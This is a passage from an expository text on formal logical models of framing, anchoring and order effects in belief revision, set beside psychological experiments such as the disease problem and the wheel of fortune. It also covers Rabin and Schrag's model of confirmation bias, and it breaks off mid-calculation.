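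The groups could have started with different prior orders, but nothing suggests that two classroom samples from the same universities differed enough to produce a 50-point gap, or that such a difference would recur in the same direction in replications around the world.

The framing function doesn't solve the problem either. It assigns readings to sets of worlds, so both descriptions have the same possible readings, and the definition doesn't connect the choice of reading to the wording.

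Another difficulty is that the experiments measured choices, whereas a revision rule produces beliefs. We can connect the two by treating "surgery is the better treatment" as a proposition that the agent may come to believe. The description must then affect whether the agent believes it. Logicians have tried to model this effect in two ways: by adding something to the content of a belief, and by letting the description determine what the agent thinks about next.

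### Beliefs that have topics

In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) observe that two sentences can be true in the same worlds but be about different things. "90% survive" is about survival, and "10% die" is about death. They therefore give each proposition a topic as well as a set of worlds. Topics can be parts of larger topics. They can also be combined, so "John is tall and handsome" is about both John's height and his looks.

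They combine this with a distinction from psychology between working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about now, and long-term memory, which holds everything the person has stored. An agent has a finite number of memory cells. Each cell consists of a non-empty set of worlds O, which represents its information, and a topic a. One cell at a time is active as working memory. Long-term memory pools all the cells, so its information is the set of worlds that belong to every cell's O, and its topic b combines all their topics.

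For any sentence φ, the truth conditions are:

- The agent actively believes φ if φ is true in every world in O, and the topic of φ is part of a, where O and a belong to the active cell.
- The agent passively believes φ if φ is true in every world in long-term memory, and the topic of φ is part of b.

The first half of each condition resembles the definition of belief for plausibility orders, with O in place of the top-ranked worlds, but the second half is new.

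Berto and Özgün's main example is a physician who believes that certain patients should have surgery with a 90% one-month survival rate, but not that they should have surgery with a 10% first-month mortality. Let G be the set of worlds where these two sentences are true. Suppose the physician has two memory cells. One has the information G and the topic "surgery and survival". The other has the topic "surgery and mortality" but contains no information, so its set includes all the worlds. If the first cell is active, the conditions give these results:

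| Belief | True in all the relevant worlds? | Topic included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery with 90% survival, active | yes | yes | believed |
| Surgery with 10% mortality, active | yes | no | not believed |
| Surgery with 90% survival, passive | yes | yes | believed |
| Surgery with 10% mortality, passive | yes | yes | believed |

The physician understands mortality perfectly well and has the information needed to reach the second belief, but isn't thinking about death at the moment.

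This explains why a belief formed under one description may not carry over to the other. It explains the experiment less well. People in the mortality group had just read about deaths, so the topic was already in their working memory. If the information G had been there too, they would have actively believed that patients should have the surgery. For them to lack this belief, the wording must have activated a cell with different information, such as the second one. The explanation then no longer depends on a missing topic, and the logic has no rule for which cell a description activates.

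A person who would choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other is even harder to represent. One cell would have to imply that surgery is better and another that it isn't. No world belongs to both, so long-term memory would contain no worlds. By the definition above, the agent would then passively believe every sentence whose topic it has grasped. Berto and Özgün allow contradictions in long-term memory because real people store conflicting beliefs, but those people don't go on to believe everything about surgery.

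The theory also makes a prediction that would be easy to test. Berto and Özgün assume that "not" adds no topic of its own, so "10 of 100 do not survive" and "90 of 100 survive" are both about survival. If differences in topic cause the framing effect, people should respond the same way to these two descriptions, and differently only when the word "die" is used.

*Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, a preregistered study of 425 North Americans, found no significant relation between people's working memory capacity and the size of the framing effect in the disease problem. This evidence doesn't support the idea that people are susceptible to framing because their working memory is too small to hold both descriptions. The result doesn't count against Berto and Özgün's logic, which depends on what working memory contains and not on how much it can hold.

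The logic describes a state of belief but not how it is revised. Berto and Özgün call their treatment of working memory "rather static" and leave the effect of new information to future work. A natural extension would give each report both a set of worlds and a topic. The agent would use the set to revise its plausibility order, as before, and add the topic to its working memory. It would then have the same order after "90 survive" as after "10 die", but different active beliefs. A universal method would therefore still reach the truth, though the agent might fail to think of what it knows when it has to choose. A narrowed reading is more harmful because it distorts the order itself.

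### The same considerations in a different order

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, leave propositions as they are and look at the process by which an agent reaches a verdict. The agent has to decide on a target proposition, such as "program A is better than program B". On the way, it considers some background propositions one at a time. For each proposition, it has an initial disposition, which is the judgment it would make if it considered that proposition alone. The agent then follows these rules:

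- If the propositions it has already accepted imply the new one, it accepts the new one. If they imply its negation, it accepts the negation.
- If they imply neither, it follows its initial disposition.

Suppose that a technician is disposed to accept three propositions about the pump. The indicator light is green. If the light is green, the pump works. The pump does not work, because no water is coming out. The verdict then depends on the order in which the technician considers them:

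| Step | Starting with the light | Starting with the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The light is green: accept | The pump does not work: accept |
| 2 | If the light is green, the pump works: accept | The light is green: accept |
| 3 | The pump does not work: reject | If the light is green, the pump works: reject |
| Verdict | The pump works | The pump does not work |

Gold and List call such dispositions implicitly inconsistent with respect to the target. The agent is disposed to accept two consistent sets of propositions, one of which implies the target and the other its negation. They show that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts exactly when the agent's dispositions are inconsistent in this way. The agent can easily miss the inconsistency, because it need not be disposed to accept any proposition together with its negation. The technician would have to combine all three propositions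 to find it.

They apply this to the disease problem by assuming that people are disposed to accept two principles: that it isn't worth risking that nobody will be saved when some people could be saved for certain, and that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death when there is a chance that nobody will die. When the programs are described in terms of lives saved, the first principle comes to mind and the agent chooses program A; when they are described in terms of deaths, the second comes to mind and the agent chooses program D. The agent stops once it has a verdict, so it never has to confront the other principle.

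The same explanation covers cases where only the question changes. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people considered pairs of gambles such as these:

- an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1
- a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing $0.50

Both gambles are worth $1.40 on average. Many people preferred to play the first but asked a higher price for the second. In a follow-up at a casino, 81% of those who chose the safer gamble in such pairs put a higher price on the other. Gold and List suggest that choosing makes people think first about the chance of winning, while pricing makes them think first about the prize. A 1989 study gives this some support, finding that people who reversed their preferences spent more of their time looking at payoffs when setting prices than when choosing.

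Gold and List offer no such evidence for the disease problem. Their theorem shows when different orders can produce different verdicts, but they acknowledge that whether a description in terms of deaths makes people consider these propositions in this order is an empirical question.

Their process fits the set-of-worlds model better than it first appears. Each proposition the technician is disposed to accept is a set of worlds. Accepting it is the cautious conditioning described earlier, in which the agent refuses any proposition that would delete all its remaining worlds. The two descriptions of the disease problem can therefore count as the same observation, with the same direct effect, as the model requires. They lead to different beliefs because they prompt the agent to revise by different propositions afterward. The model can't explain why the wording prompts different revisions, but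 it can represent those revisions and the beliefs that result.

The outcome also depends heavily on the revision rule. Gold and List mention an alternative rule under which the agent follows its disposition on the new proposition and gives up earlier ones, as in lexicographic revision. If the technician starts with all worlds tied and applies lexicographic revision to the same two sequences, both conclusions are reversed. The sequence that starts with the light now leads to the belief that the pump doesn't work, because that proposition comes last.

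In both versions, the agent keeps or gives up propositions according to when it received them. In *The Logic of Framing*, Den Haan (2015) argues for a more flexible, non-monotonic process, in which considering more information can make the agent withdraw a conclusion even if nothing contradicts the information that led to it.

### Whether the wording is evidence

Tversky and Kahneman regard framing effects as clear failures of rationality because the effects violate the principle of invariance. Under this principle, a person who would recognize on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem should make the same choice under both. The two consider this principle so basic that choice theorists usually assume it without stating it.

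The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects the principle for some cases. Kühberger retells Bermúdez's example of Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can see the sacrifice as obeying Artemis or as murdering his daughter. He may prefer obeying Artemis to abandoning his fleet, and prefer abandoning his fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez holds that this can be rational, because each description brings out a real reason and a difficult decision may involve conflicting reasons.

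This defense is weaker for the classic experiments. Kühberger notes that it is hard to justify different attitudes to a project with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance of failure. The defense also doesn't save the set-of-worlds model. Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit the same act, so neither gives him new information. The descriptions change how he values the act, and a plausibility order doesn't represent values.

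Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offer a defense of the model that does work. They point out that people tend to describe something in terms of a property when there is more of it than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full, for example, has probably watched it being filled. So a listener who hears "90 survive" can reasonably infer that survival is higher than the speaker expected, and one who hears "10 die" can infer that it is lower.

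We can build this into the model by including the speaker in the worlds. Suppose the agent already knows that 90 of 100 patients survive. It doesn't know whether this is better or worse than the surgeon expected, or which wording the surgeon will use:

- gs: better than expected, and the surgeon talks about survival
- gd: better than expected, and the surgeon talks about deaths
- bs: worse than expected, and the surgeon talks about survival
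- bd: worse than expected, and the surgeon talks about deaths

Because the agent expects speakers to behave as Sher and McKenzie describe, its prior order ranks gs and bd together at the top and gd and bs together below. The statement about survival rates is true in all four worlds, but hearing the surgeon talk about survival is the observation {gs, bs}, and hearing the surgeon talk about deaths is {gd, bd}. Since the two frames are different observations, they can have different effects in the model. Under all three revision rules, hearing about survival leads the agent to believe that the result is better than expected, and hearing about deaths leads it to believe that the result is worse.

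This inference gives the agent a false initial belief if gd is the actual world, perhaps because the surgeon is unusually frank about deaths. A further report that the results are better than expected corrects this belief under conditioning and lexicographic revision. Under minimal revision, the agent also comes to believe that the results are good, but gs becomes the most plausible world, so the agent now wrongly believes that the surgeon talked about survival.

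The researchers chose the wording in the experiments to create two conditions, so it carried no information about expectations. A participant who treated it as a hint would have reasoned sensibly to an unsupported conclusion. Researchers could test whether participants did this by telling them that a coin toss decided the wording. An agent that believed this would rank all four worlds equally and learn nothing about the quality of the results from either wording. If the framing effect remained at full strength, participants could not have been relying on the speaker's choice of words.

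The explanation fits the disease problem better than the surgery problem. In the disease problem, only the certain option has a one-sided description, because the description of the gamble includes both good and bad outcomes. In the surgery problem, participants read about both treatments in the same terms. If mentioning survival suggests better results than expected, it does so for both radiation and surgery, and this alone gives no reason to switch between them.

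The one-sided description may also matter because "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. If a reader takes it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and takes "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die, the two descriptions are no longer equivalent. The first allows for more than 200 survivors and the second for fewer, so the sets of worlds they describe overlap only where exactly 200 people survive. A preference for the first program over the second then needs no special explanation.

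Some evidence supports this. Kühberger reports a study by James Druckman in which the certain option was "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. It also disappears when researchers leave out the statement that the gamble may save nobody. But Kühberger points out that the first result could have another explanation, because the complete description adds the missing number and also mixes positive and negative wording.

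According to fuzzy-trace theory, another psychological account, people reduce numbers to a simple gist. They turn "200 people will be saved" into "some people will be saved", and "400 people will die" into "some people will die". In terms of possible worlds, the reader replaces each description's set of worlds with a larger set, and the two larger sets differ. This is the reverse of the narrowing that Papadamos and Gierasimczuk call framing. People go wrong because they lose the detail that would have shown the two programs to be the same. Both descriptions start with the same set of worlds, so the model needs a function that assigns readings to sentences to represent this.

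Experiments with animals suggest that wording can't fully explain framing effects. Kühberger describes a study in which Barnaby Marsh and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one or seven food pellets. The birds then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Either option was a gain for the birds that expected one pellet and a loss for those that expected seven. The starlings showed a framing effect comparable to that in people, though no speaker had chosen any words. The set-of-worlds model can easily allow for this difference, because the two groups' earlier experiences could have given them different plausibility orders before the choice.

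Kühberger concludes that framing effects reflect the complexity of communication and are not simply a sign of irrationality. But he doesn't think communication alone explains them. In a 2023 study he cites, Hilde Huizenga and colleagues turned four theories of the disease problem into formal models and tested them against one another. Most participants did not fit any single model and seemed to follow a mixture.

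## Anchoring as minimal change with an early choice

In Papadamos and Gierasimczuk's model of anchoring bias, the agent also narrows each report, but its current plausibility order determines how, and it never remains undecided afterward. They have in mind decisions made under pressure, and one of their examples is a student who runs out of time in a multiple-choice exam and picks the answer that resembles something in recently read notes.

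### The anchored rules

When an observation p arrives, an anchored agent takes three steps:

1. It finds min(p), the most plausible worlds where p is true.
2. It applies its revision rule to min(p) instead of p.
3. If several worlds now tie for the top, it picks one of them at random. Under lexicographic and minimal revision, the chosen world moves above all others. Under conditioning, the agent deletes every world except the chosen one.

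As we saw, lexicographic revision by min(p) is the same as minimal revision by p. Minimal revision by min(p) is too, because all the worlds in min(p) are equally plausible. Anchored lexicographic revision and anchored minimal revision are therefore the same method, which is minimal revision followed by a random choice.

The random choice matters only if the prior order contains ties. If it has none, minimal revision creates none, so min(p) is always a single world and the anchored agent behaves exactly like an agent that uses ordinary minimal revision.

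Anchored conditioning is far more drastic, because it leaves the agent with only one world after a single observation. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk describe it as "impatient", and as the usual kind of conditioning until several worlds tie as most plausible. But their definition applies the rule only to min(p), so the first observation already deletes every world outside min(p), and the random choice keeps just one of the rest.

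This can go wrong even when no worlds are tied in plausibility. Suppose the agent has the prior w, t, s, r for the pump-and-valve machine, and t is the actual world, where only the pump works. The agent hears that the pump works, which is true in w and t. Of these, w is more plausible, so the agent deletes t. When it later hears that the valve is broken, it has no world left. Ordinary conditioning would have kept t and found the truth at that point.

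No other prior helps, because the stream may begin with "the pump works" whether w or t is the actual world, and an agent that keeps only one world after this report can't be right in both cases. So anchored conditioning is not universal.

Anchored lexicographic revision isn't universal either. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk infer this from the failure of minimal revision, and the example of the two infections confirms that the random choice doesn't help. If the prior ranks both single infections above the double one, no test result produces a tie at the top, so the agent fails just as it does under minimal revision. If the prior instead ties "only infection A" with "both infections", the diagnosis of a patient who has only A depends on the random choice. If the agent picks "both" after the first positive test, no later result will correct it.

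### What an early guess gains and costs

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk use an example with four new worlds, again called w, r, s and t. The actual world is s. The prior ranks w first, then t and s together, then r. The first observation is {r, s, t}, and the observation {s} first arrives at step k.

The first observation rules out w, and t and s are the most plausible worlds that remain. An agent that uses ordinary conditioning or ordinary minimal revision stays undecided between them until step k. The anchored agents choose at once:

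- Anchored conditioning picks s with probability one half and is then right from the first step, k − 1 steps earlier than ordinary conditioning. Otherwise it picks t and deletes s, so it never finds the truth.
- Anchored minimal revision also picks s with probability one half. If it picks t, the observation {s} moves s to the top at step k and undoes the mistake.

In this example, guessing never makes anchored minimal revision slower than the ordinary version, and sometimes makes it much faster. That isn't true in general, because the agent records its guess in the plausibility order, where it can affect later steps.

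To see this, add a sensor to the machine, so that there are three parts and eight worlds. All the worlds start tied, all three parts in fact work, and the agent receives a separate report about each part. Ordinary minimal revision reaches the truth after three reports. An anchored agent may proceed as follows:

| Report | Most plausible worlds that fit | World chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The pump works | all four worlds with a working pump | all but the sensor work |
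| The valve works | all but the sensor work | no choice needed |
| The sensor works | all three work; all but the valve work | all but the valve work |

The agent now believes that the valve is broken. The last report also moved the actual world up to second place, so one more report that the valve works would correct the mistake. But a sound and complete stream need not repeat that report. If only reports about the pump and the sensor follow, the agent never corrects its mistake.

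The table below gives the probability that the agent has settled on the actual world alone after hearing about one, two and all three parts. The last row adds a comparison agent that revises in the ordinary way, by any of the three rules, and picks among the tied worlds only when someone asks for an answer, without changing its order.

| Method | One part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
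| Ordinary revision, any of the three rules | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Anchored conditioning | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Anchored lexicographic or minimal revision | 25% | 50% | 88% |
| Ordinary revision with a guess on request | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Anchored minimal revision does better than ordinary revision while the evidence is incomplete. Once the agent has heard about every part, anchored revision does worse, because in one case in eight the agent still holds a wrong guess and needs to hear an earlier report again. The agent that guesses when asked gets the same early benefit without the later disadvantage. Having an answer ready therefore helps, but treating it as evidence causes the later errors.

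### Simulations with limited resources

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk tested the anchored methods on the same kind of random problems they had used for the stubborn and framed agents. When the agents could process the whole sequence, anchored conditioning and anchored lexicographic revision did worse than their ordinary versions. Anchored minimal revision was the only biased method in the study that did not do worse than its ordinary version.

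Since anchored lexicographic and anchored minimal revision are the same method by definition, the different verdicts must come mainly from the baselines they were compared with. Ordinary lexicographic revision succeeded in almost every test, so anchoring could hardly improve on it. Ordinary minimal revision failed in about a fifth of the tests, and some of these failures were presumably ties that a random choice could break in favor of the actual world.

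In a further experiment, each agent had a budget between 0 and 100. Every revision halved the budget, and the agent stopped revising once it fell below 1. An agent that starts with 100 has 50 left after one revision and about 0.8 after seven, so no agent can revise more than seven times. If all budgets are equally likely, agents revise 5.7 times on average. The sequences contain about fifteen observations, so most agents miss more than half of the sequence.

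Under these conditions, the anchored methods did better than the ordinary ones, and minimal revision improved the most. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk call this significant because real agents usually have limited resources. They also see it as partly rehabilitating minimal revision.

The reason is probably the same as in the three-part machine example. An agent that has to stop early often has several worlds tied as most plausible. It passes the test only if the actual world is the single most plausible one, so an undecided agent scores nothing even when it has correctly narrowed the possibilities to two. An agent that picks one of the two at random is right half the time. The test doesn't penalize wrong answers more than indecision. If it did, as a doctor choosing a treatment might want, guessing could easily lose its advantage.

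For conditioning, the result is hard to reconcile with the definition. Suppose, as in the earlier estimates, that there are five worlds, each true observation has an even chance of ruling out each rival, and the prior has no ties. Anchored conditioning then finds the actual world in about 39% of cases, because only the first observation counts. Ordinary conditioning also finds it in 39% of cases after one observation, but in 61% after two different ones and 88% after four. If all worlds start tied, anchored conditioning still succeeds in 39% of cases. Ordinary conditioning then succeeds in 6% after one observation and 32% after two, but overtakes anchored conditioning at the third, with 59%.

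So conditioning as defined should benefit from anchoring only when the prior has many ties and the agent hears very little. The program may do something milder, since Papadamos and Gierasimczuk describe it as selecting one of the tied worlds "to be the conjecture", which need not involve deleting the others. If the program only picks a conjecture and leaves the order unchanged, it corresponds to the last row of the table above. Then an anchored method can do no worse on average than the ordinary one, and we learn little from the simulations about the harm of acting on a guess.

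### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman named anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than this number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10, and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

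The starting point can also come from the person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated, but not far enough.

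In both experiments, people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. Minimal change can represent this well if the starting value determines the prior order. Let the worlds be the possible percentages, ranked by how close they are to the number on the wheel. Suppose the participant then concludes that the answer must lie between 25% and 45%. An agent that started from 10 now believes 25%, and one that started from 65 believes 45%. We chose the range to match the medians, so this example doesn't test the model. But it agrees with a common psychological explanation, in which people adjust only until they reach the first value that seems plausible.

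One such step doesn't distinguish minimal revision from conditioning or lexicographic revision, because all three put the nearest value in the range on top. They differ at the next step. Suppose the agent that started from 65% learns that 45% is wrong. Under conditioning or lexicographic revision, it moves to 44%. Under minimal revision, it returns to its arbitrary starting value of 65%, because the first step moved only 45% to the top and left everything else in the old order. It therefore no longer believes that the answer lies between 25% and 45%.

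The model doesn't explain why the wheel should affect the order. Participants saw that the number was random. "The wheel shows 65" is compatible with every possible answer, so an agent that starts with no opinion about the percentage should still have none after learning this. We therefore have to build the anchor into the prior ourselves.

That gap matters less if random numbers have little influence. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an overall effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), which remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the evidence suggests that the effect is smaller or even absent when the anchor is a random number, as with the wheel of fortune, when people merely happen to see a number, or when the anchor concerns a different kind of quantity.

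*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, supports the same conclusion. Anchors that carried less information about the right answer had smaller effects, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were less affected. Some of what we call anchoring may therefore be a sensible response to a number that looks like a hint. A hint fits the model more easily than an arbitrary number does, because a hint is an observation that favors some worlds over others.

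### The first item or the last

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk describe anchoring as the influence of the last information received before a decision, while most psychologists describe it as the influence of the first value a person considers. The wheel of fortune experiment fits both descriptions because each participant saw only one number, which was both the first value considered and the latest information before the estimate.

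The paper applies one definition of anchoring to different revision rules, and the results don't all fit its own description. Under anchored minimal revision, the agent always believes the latest observation, so the last item does dominate. Under anchored conditioning, the first observation fixes the agent's belief forever, and later observations can only agree with it or leave the agent with no possible worlds.

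In minimal revision, the latest observation determines which worlds can be at the top, and the prior order largely determines which of them gets there. The agent in the earlier example has the prior w, t, s, r. After hearing that the valve is broken and then that the pump is broken, it believes that only the valve works. If it hears the reports in the opposite order, it believes that only the pump works. In each case it accepts the latest report and otherwise stays as close to its initial optimism as it can. With lexicographic revision, it would conclude from either order that both parts are broken.

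Psychologists call a stronger influence of early items a primacy effect, and a stronger influence of late ones a recency effect. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model that predicts when each should occur. The person holds a degree of belief B between 0 and 1, which acts as the anchor for the next adjustment. In its simplest form, an item of strength a changes the belief like this:

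- if it supports the hypothesis, the new belief is B + a(1 − B)
- if it counts against the hypothesis, the new belief is B − aB

Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe a contrast or surprise effect. The more strongly someone believes a hypothesis, the more a negative item of evidence lowers the belief and the less a positive one raises it.

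Suppose someone starts at 50% and receives one positive and one negative item, each of strength 0.5. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If the negative item comes first, the belief falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The last item has the larger effect because the first has already pushed the belief in the other direction. Two positive items each multiply the remaining doubt, 1 − B, by a fixed factor, so their order makes no difference. The model therefore predicts a recency effect for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

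*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tests these predictions. Participants showed recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and the effect was stronger when the items differed more in value. It persisted after training designed to help them understand the task.

Hogarth and Einhorn also expected order effects to depend on when people give their judgments. For short, simple tasks, they predicted recency if people judge after every item and primacy if people judge only once, at the end. For complex tasks, they predicted recency in both cases, because people who have to remember a lot fall back on judging step by step.

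Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this with a criminal case. They gave 159 people four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defense, with either side first. Some participants judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and their final judgments averaged 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defense did. The others judged only after each complete set, and order made no significant difference for them. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole, and order again had no significant effect. The recency effect among people who judged after every piece fits the model, but its absence in the other groups does not fit the prediction for complex tasks.

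The revision model suggests a reason why the response mode could matter. An agent that hears both reports about the machine before it revises can combine them into the single observation {r}. Even minimal revision then leads it to conclude that neither part works, whatever the order of the reports. The same agent shows an order effect if it revises after each report. In this respect, it resembles the participants in Qiao and Lagnado's experiments. But its revisions are too extreme, because after two contradictory reports it accepts the second completely, whereas the participants moved by about twenty percentage points.

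Their data also suggest a different explanation. Participants who judged step by step rated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. Their judgments of guilt were close to what Bayes' theorem implies given these ratings and their previous judgment. If the strength of each piece of evidence is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. So the order may have changed how strong the evidence seemed to people rather than how they combined it.

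*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) reviews experiments on persuasion, memory and impressions. The last item usually dominates if researchers test people soon afterward, while the first tends to dominate after a long delay. A plausibility order doesn't change between observations, so none of the revision rules can produce this reversal without an added account of memory.

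Allahverdyan and Galstyan also question the common argument that confirmation bias leads to primacy because the first message turns people against the second. In their model, an agent largely ignores opinions far from its own, yet the later of two opposite messages has more influence. For example, suppose an agent is evenly divided between yes and no. If it hears from someone certain of no and then from someone certain of yes, it ends up at 53% for yes. The first message changes the agent's opinion in a way that makes the second more effective.

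### Fast upgrades and slow inferences

If anchoring comes from adjustments that stop too early, a model should include what stops them. In the simulations by Papadamos and Gierasimczuk, the agent runs out of resources for taking in evidence. In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets, 2021), the agent uses resources to work out what follows from the evidence, but not to take it in.

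They start from dual-process theories in psychology, which divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and fits new information into what a person already believes. System 2 takes effort and reasons deliberately, one step at a time. In the models described so far, agents need no System 2 because every possible world is closed under logic. An agent that believes the premises of an argument therefore also believes its conclusion, however long the argument is.

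To avoid this, Solaki and colleagues add impossible worlds to the plausibility order. An impossible world is a list of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. It might contain "the valve is broken" and "if the valve is broken, the machine needs repair", but not "the machine needs repair". The only restriction is that it may not contain both a sentence and its negation. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds, possible or impossible.

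The agent can change this order in two ways. A fast upgrade is lexicographic revision, and it uses none of the agent's resources. A slow step applies a rule of inference, such as modus ponens, which derives "b" from "a" and "if a, then b". The step replaces a world that contains the premises with one that also contains the conclusion, in the same place in the order. If the conclusion would contradict something in the world, the agent recognizes the world as impossible and discards it.

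Each slow step uses up resources such as time and memory. In one of their examples, the agent starts with 5 units of time and 10 of memory:

| Step | Cost in time and memory | Time and memory left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a double negation | 3 and 1 | 2 and 9 |
| Apply modus ponens | 2 and 2 | 0 and 7 |
| Join the two conclusions with "and" | 2 and 2 | not affordable |

The agent now knows both conclusions separately but can't combine them. It has plenty of memory left but no time.

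Running out of resources in this way does less harm than anchored conditioning. Slow steps eliminate only impossible worlds, because a possible world already contains every conclusion the agent could draw. So an agent that stops reasoning too early may miss some conclusions, but its completed steps never eliminate the actual world.

Their example of anchoring concerns someone who is thinking about buying a new smartphone. The buyer considers three ranges for its usual price and the same three for the store's offer. A tag in the store gives an original price of 1,200 and a reduced price of 1,100. The buyer then goes through these steps:

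1. A fast upgrade moves the worlds where the usual price is between 1,200 and 1,300, and the offer is between 1,100 and 1,200, to the top.
2. The most plausible world now contains these prices and the sentence "if these are the prices, it is a good bargain", but not yet the conclusion.
3. One application of modus ponens adds the conclusion. The buyer believes that the phone is a good bargain and buys it.

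Without the original price on the tag, the buyer would not have drawn this conclusion.

The example shows how an anchor can affect a decision, but not how an adjustment stops early. The buyer never runs out of resources, and the slow step completes the anchor's influence instead of correcting it. The buyer also accepts the anchor as information about the market price, so it isn't arbitrary. Solaki and colleagues describe anchoring as relying too heavily on the first piece of information. But the tag dominates here because lexicographic revision gives priority to the newest piece, so a later report of a lower market price would replace it.

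Their framework can represent an adjustment that does stop early. Suppose someone starts from 65%, decides that this is too high and the answer must be at most 60%, then decides that 60% is still too high, and so on in steps of 5 percentage points. If each step takes 2 units of time and the person has 5, they can take only two steps, so the adjustment ends at 55% whatever the correct answer is.

Solaki and colleagues treat framing in a similar way. An agent hears that 10% of patients die within a month of surgery and upgrades accordingly. The most plausible world then contains this sentence and the conditional that connects it to a 90% survival rate, but not the survival rate. The agent therefore believes the mortality rate but not the survival rate until it takes one slow inference step. Unlike Berto and Özgün's theory of topics, this account explains how the agent can overcome the effect,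 but it makes the effect depend on an inference that most people would find easy.

In their example of stereotypes, a waiter has three dishes for three guests. He expects Jack, an animal rights activist, to get the vegan dish and John, a regular customer, to get the meat. The third guest, Jill, is close to Jack, and the waiter assumes she shares his views. On hearing that John ordered fish, the waiter accepts this at once but doesn't yet conclude that Jill must have ordered the meat. Reaching that conclusion takes deliberate reasoning, which overrides the stereotype.

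If each adjustment takes time, people under time pressure should make fewer adjustments and stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either about half or twice the true length. Estimates were on average 1,629 km longer after high hints than after low ones when there was a time limit, and 1,507 km longer when there was none. These two effects did not differ significantly. In another study, a time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, again without significantly increasing anchoring.

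The other two studies used unusual response formats, and the ordinary anchoring effect disappeared in them, so they are less informative about how time pressure affects it. Röseler and colleagues also acknowledge that people under pressure may adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. Even so, they conclude that psychologists should abandon the current version of the theory, in which people move steadily away from the anchor and stop too soon.

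Limited resources may still play a role. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that anchoring became stronger under cognitive load, an additional demand on attention or memory, and concluded that the overall pattern was most consistent with theories of adjustment and of noisy judgment. The framework by Solaki and colleagues can accommodate both findings because it sets separate limits on time and memory, and reaching either limit can halt the reasoning. But until someone measures how much time and memory each step uses, the framework can accommodate many other findings equally well.

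## How people update on sequences of evidence

If people follow the threshold model of confirmation bias, their opinions should stay the same through several contrary reports and then change all at once. This change is bound to happen if the same true report keeps coming. A rival model from economics predicts that people react to evidence from the start but can stay wrong however much of it they receive.

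### Reading contrary evidence as support

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe an agent that has to decide between two hypotheses, here that the valve works and that it is broken, and at first finds them equally likely. The agent receives one report at a time, and each report is correct with probability a, which is above one half. It updates by Bayes' theorem, but when a report contradicts the hypothesis it currently finds more likely, it has probability q of misreading it as support for that hypothesis. (Here q is a probability, not the observation that the valve works.) It reads all other reports correctly, including every report that arrives while it is undecided, and it doesn't know that it misreads any.

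All reports are equally strong, so the agent's belief depends only on how many more reports it has perceived for one hypothesis than for the other. Suppose that the valve is broken but the agent currently thinks it works. The next report can seem to support this belief in two ways. It may falsely say that the valve works, which has probability 1 − a, or it may truthfully say that the valve is broken and the agent misreads it, which has probability aq. The total probability of apparent support is

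y = (1 − a) + aq

If y is at most one half, the agent is certain to become undecided again sooner or later, which gives the truth another chance. If y is above one half, the lead of the wrong hypothesis tends to grow. From a lead of m reports, the probability that the agent ever becomes undecided again is then only ((1 − y)/y)^m. Error can therefore become permanent exactly when

q > 1 − 1/(2a)

For reports that are correct 70% of the time, this bound is about 0.29. More accurate reports raise it, but never above one half.

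We can also work out how often permanent error happens. Let a = 0.75 and q = 0.5. When the agent leans the wrong way, y is 0.625, so from a lead of one report it becomes undecided again with probability 0.6. When it leans the right way, the probability of apparent support is 0.875, and it becomes undecided again with probability 1/7. If P is the probability that an undecided agent ends up permanently wrong, then

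P = 0.25 × 0.4 + (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1/7) × P

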